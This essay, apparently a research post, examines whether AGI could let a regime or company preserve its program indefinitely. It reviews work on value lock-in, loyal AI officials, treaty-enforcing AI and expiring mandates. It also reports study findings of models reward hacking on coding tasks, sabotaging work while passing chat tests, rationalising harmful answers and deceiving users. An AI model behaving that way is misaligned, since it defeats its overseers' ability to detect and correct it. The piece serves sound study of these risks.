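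The successions after Stalin and Mao are thin evidence that heirs soften a regime. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Joseph Torigian, who wrote a book on both power struggles, disputes that the rivals were competing over policy. That need not contradict Caplan, because the rivals may all have wanted to relax the terror. Within weeks of Stalin's death, even his former police chief, Beria, proposed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. China's later history is a bigger problem for Caplan. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Xi Jinping has reversed the post-Mao reforms on nearly every front, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Broken China Dream*. Succession seems to make it harder to predict whether a regime will soften or harden. An AGI that held the regime's program fixed would prevent reforms like Deng's, but also reversals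 like Xi's.

### The argument that AGI makes lock-in possible

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed argument that AGI could end the need for succession. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still involve change. For example, a society could be locked into holding elections forever without anyone knowing who will win them. They worry most about value lock-in, in which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely to adopt any others for millions of years.

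Their argument starts with how a founder's views could be stored. A founder's writings don't cover questions the founder never considered, whereas an AGI could learn the founder's views in great detail and then judge new cases. Keeping several copies of the AGI would protect it against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies reduces the chance of error to 0.03%, and a vote among five reduces it to 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

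The institution also needs loyal staff, and AI systems would replace people in that role. A system that learns on the job might slowly change its goals, so the institution could often reset it to a state it had already tested. For hard decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each differently and compare their answers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

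Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already had no serious military or economic rival, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then watch for anyone trying to build a competing power or weapons of mass destruction.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. They consider the argument solid on storage and defense, and are less sure about loyalty. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by halting all progress.

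### Which causes of instability would disappear?

The same paper lists four reasons why governments have not lasted in the past.

| Cause | What AGI would change | What else the institution would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age, and copies survive accidents and assassins | A way to keep the copies' goals the same |
| Rebellion | AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might change sides | Much greater force than the population has |
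| New technology that favors other values | A dominant group could adopt the technology first | Dominance, or an end to major inventions |
| Foreign intervention | Little by itself | A world government or a secure balance of power |

AGI deals most directly with death and with disloyal supporters. Death may matter less than Caplan thought. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. National leaders since 1875 have left office 23 times per hundred years in power. Death and illness account for about two of those exits, so removing them would lengthen the average stay by about five months. For the average to reach a thousand years, the rate would have to fall to 0.1 exits per hundred years, which would require removing almost every other cause of exit as well. The economist Robin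 Hanson similarly argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that immortality alone is "far from sufficient" for stable values or a takeover.

Sandberg's figure, though, measures how long one person rules, while Caplan was concerned with how long a program lasts. A program may survive a coup within the ruling party or end with a peaceful succession. Preserving it does not require keeping the ruler alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI in the 1950s to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies might fight each other, since each could want power for itself. An AI trained to serve a written program would have less reason to fight, and would also be a safer heir for a living ruler.

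An AI programmed only to obey one person has no guidance after that person dies. To keep ruling after his death, a dictator would have to leave the AI instructions and decide whether anyone could change them.

### Promises that outlast the people who made them

AGI might also let governments keep a program in place by agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, or give a "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. Neither country would then have to trust the other's next leader. Such a treaty could prevent a war, but it could also stay in force after both countries came to regret it.

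Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the problem that such treaties would solve, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A sincere promise may not be enough, because the officials who made it can leave office or change their minds. A model that refused to help with an attack would be more convincing, but engineers would use that model to build the next one, and the refusal would have to carry over each time. If each new generation had a 99% chance of keeping the refusal, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting ten generations and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred.

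Fresh copies of the original model could check each new generation to keep small errors from building up. But the original would eventually be much less capable than the systems it checked, and might miss subtle changes. Patell and Guest also warn that a model whose goals nobody can change is dangerous if the goals turn out to be wrong, and that malicious rulers could use the same technology.

### Objections to permanent rule by AGI

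It may be impossible to specify goals well enough for an AGI to follow them for centuries. An instruction like "Preserve the revolution" doesn't cover how to treat digital people or settlers on Mars. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could store a whole mind that understood the founders' purposes, and that it wouldn't have to get every detail right. If its AI judges disagreed on a question, it could choose a safe but mediocre answer and forbid further inquiry. This would work best for rulers who cared little about being right, because the institution would stay stable partly by refusing to learn.

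Another objection is that the AI may not stay loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime cannot frighten AI agents into obedience or inspire their devotion. If engineers could reliably choose an AI's goals, the regime would need neither fear nor devotion. If they couldn't, Finnveden and colleagues think the result would probably be rule by AI with the wrong goals rather than a return to ordinary politics. They also think a dominant institution would find it easier than today's labs do to choose an AI's goals, since it could test its systems slowly and would not need them to be smarter than people.

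In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with perfect control at home still has to match its neighbors' weapons and economies, and that may force it to alter its program. He says this pressure could end if one project gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it, if the major powers divide up territory and enforce the deal, or if defense becomes much easier than attack. None of these conditions holds today, with several American and Chinese labs close behind one another. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that control could last forever, but it would be no comfort to people living under such a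 government.

Rulers may also not want to limit their own future choices. Elected governments mostly try to improve people's lives, and a dictator who likes to change course every week would gain little from an AGI that held him to last week's orders. Karnofsky replies that a society without lock-in can still choose it later, and may then never be able to leave. If the chance of lock-in were one in a thousand each year, it would be 63% over a thousand years. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls to zero, and a society could try to bring it to zero. But a government would not have to decide on permanent rule all at once. It could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to plan for a few centuries.

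### How firmly training fixes a model's goals today

Current models offer some evidence on whether loyalty would last, and most of it counts against lock-in for now. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, it gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. Continuing to reward obedience to the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. Constitutions that gave reasons for their rules did no better than bare rules.

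The retrained model usually still considered its rules. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon. The figure for the model without the constitution was 34%. Mao's successors did something similar when they kept his portrait on Tiananmen Gate while dismantling his communes. An institution that checked only whether its AI still cited the founder's program could miss that the program had ended.

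Harmless training can weaken a model's values too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that after models were trained on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct attempts to get harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Maintaining a model's values can therefore take little data, but someone has to keep the original examples and want to use them.

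Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, offer more hope that good values can last. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic cases that rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, and kept more of its good behavior when they later trained it to give bad medical advice. But values affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a study of 66 values, shows that training a model to follow one can change how it behaves on others.

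Testing may not reveal such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and began to sabotage other work. After further safety training in chat conversations, the model looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

These experiments mostly show what happens when someone retrains a model. A dominant institution could prevent drift by forbidding retraining and keeping the weights frozen. At present, though, a founder's values would probably not survive a successor who had the weights, some computers and a reason to retrain the model. A program could outlast its founder only if nobody ever gained that kind of access.

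### Would a state or a firm find it easier?

A state is closer to this condition than a firm is. It already has an army and can outlaw rivals on its own territory. If states keep disappearing at the rate they have since 1816, a given state has about a two-in-three chance of lasting another century, while a typical listed company has almost none. A firm also needs customers, lenders and permission to operate. MacAskill allows that a company could become the dominant power after AGI, but it would first have to become stronger than its own government.

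A lab does have the advantage that its staff write the model's rules before any government uses it. If officials later adopted the model without retraining it, they could bring some of the lab's purposes into the state.

Companies have sometimes preserved a founder's purpose without AI. The physicist Ernst Abbe created a foundation in 1889 to own the optics company Carl Zeiss and wrote statutes that required it to support science and treat workers well. It still owns the company, more than a century after his death. But people had to interpret Abbe's wishes through two world wars and the division of Germany, and in 2004 the foundation rewrote its statutes to give its businesses a more modern form.

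An AGI could interpret such a purpose more consistently than a series of trustees. If engineers had trained the purpose into the weights, it would also pass to the buyer in a bankruptcy sale, unlike a purpose in the charter. But the buyer could train it out again, as could the lab's own directors, who must be human under Delaware law. To outlive its founders in the way that Finnveden and colleagues describe, a company's purpose would need protection from its owners, board and creditors, and from the courts. A government would probably see a company with all these protections as a threat.

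### Mandates that expire

The opposite approach is to ensure that someone can always change an AGI's instructions and that nobody keeps authority over it without renewal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the lasting danger comes from people permanently losing the ability to revise the arrangements for AI, not from handing over tasks. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think it could be good to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few chosen ones, such as voting or moral reflection.

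Since 1689, Britain has used expiry dates to control its army. The law that lets commanders enforce discipline lapses unless Parliament renews it, now at least every five years. An AGI's mandate could work similarly. The system would accept a president's or chief executive's instructions until a fixed date, and after that only if a legislature or an independent board had signed a renewal.

The designers would have to decide what happens if nobody signs the renewal. If the system shut down completely, hospitals and power grids that relied on it would fail, so the legislature would hardly dare to refuse. If it carried on as before, the expiry date would have no effect. A better default might be to continue routine services but refuse new training runs, weapons and surveillance. The renewal rule would need strong protection, since otherwise the first holder could delete it, so even this design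 depends on a small amount of lock-in.

It also requires a model that accepts correction from any lawful successor. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that this willingness, called corrigibility, remains a relative weakness of recent models. Changing the instructions by retraining is also risky. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the example of a defense ministry that trains a model to refuse less often and accidentally gets one that deceives its users.

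The main drawback of succession is that whoever wins office or buys the firm inherits the same power. Suppose each new holder has a 2% chance of being someone who would badly abuse an AGI. If the first holder's choices were locked in for a century, there would be a 2% chance of a hundred bad years, or two bad years on average. With a new holder every four years, the average would still be two bad years and each bad term would end, but the chance of at least one bad term in the century would be about 40%.

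That comparison assumes that abusive holders leave on time. If all of them managed to cancel the expiry date, the chance of permanent abuse within the century would rise from 2% to 40%, and expiring mandates would be much worse than locking in the first holder's choices. If only one in ten managed it, the chance would be about 5%. Expiring mandates would carry that extra risk, but they would let later holders correct the first holder's honest mistakes, which a locked system would repeat for the whole century.

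For a firm, the mandate could also lapse whenever control changes hands. A buyer would get the computers and the weights but would need a fresh authorization before giving the system new instructions. This would have given Twitter's users some protection when Musk took over. The arrangement would work only if the buyer could not bypass the authorization by retraining the model, so another person or body would have to hold part of the key to the weights. That holder would then have a veto over every future owner and would also need a successor.
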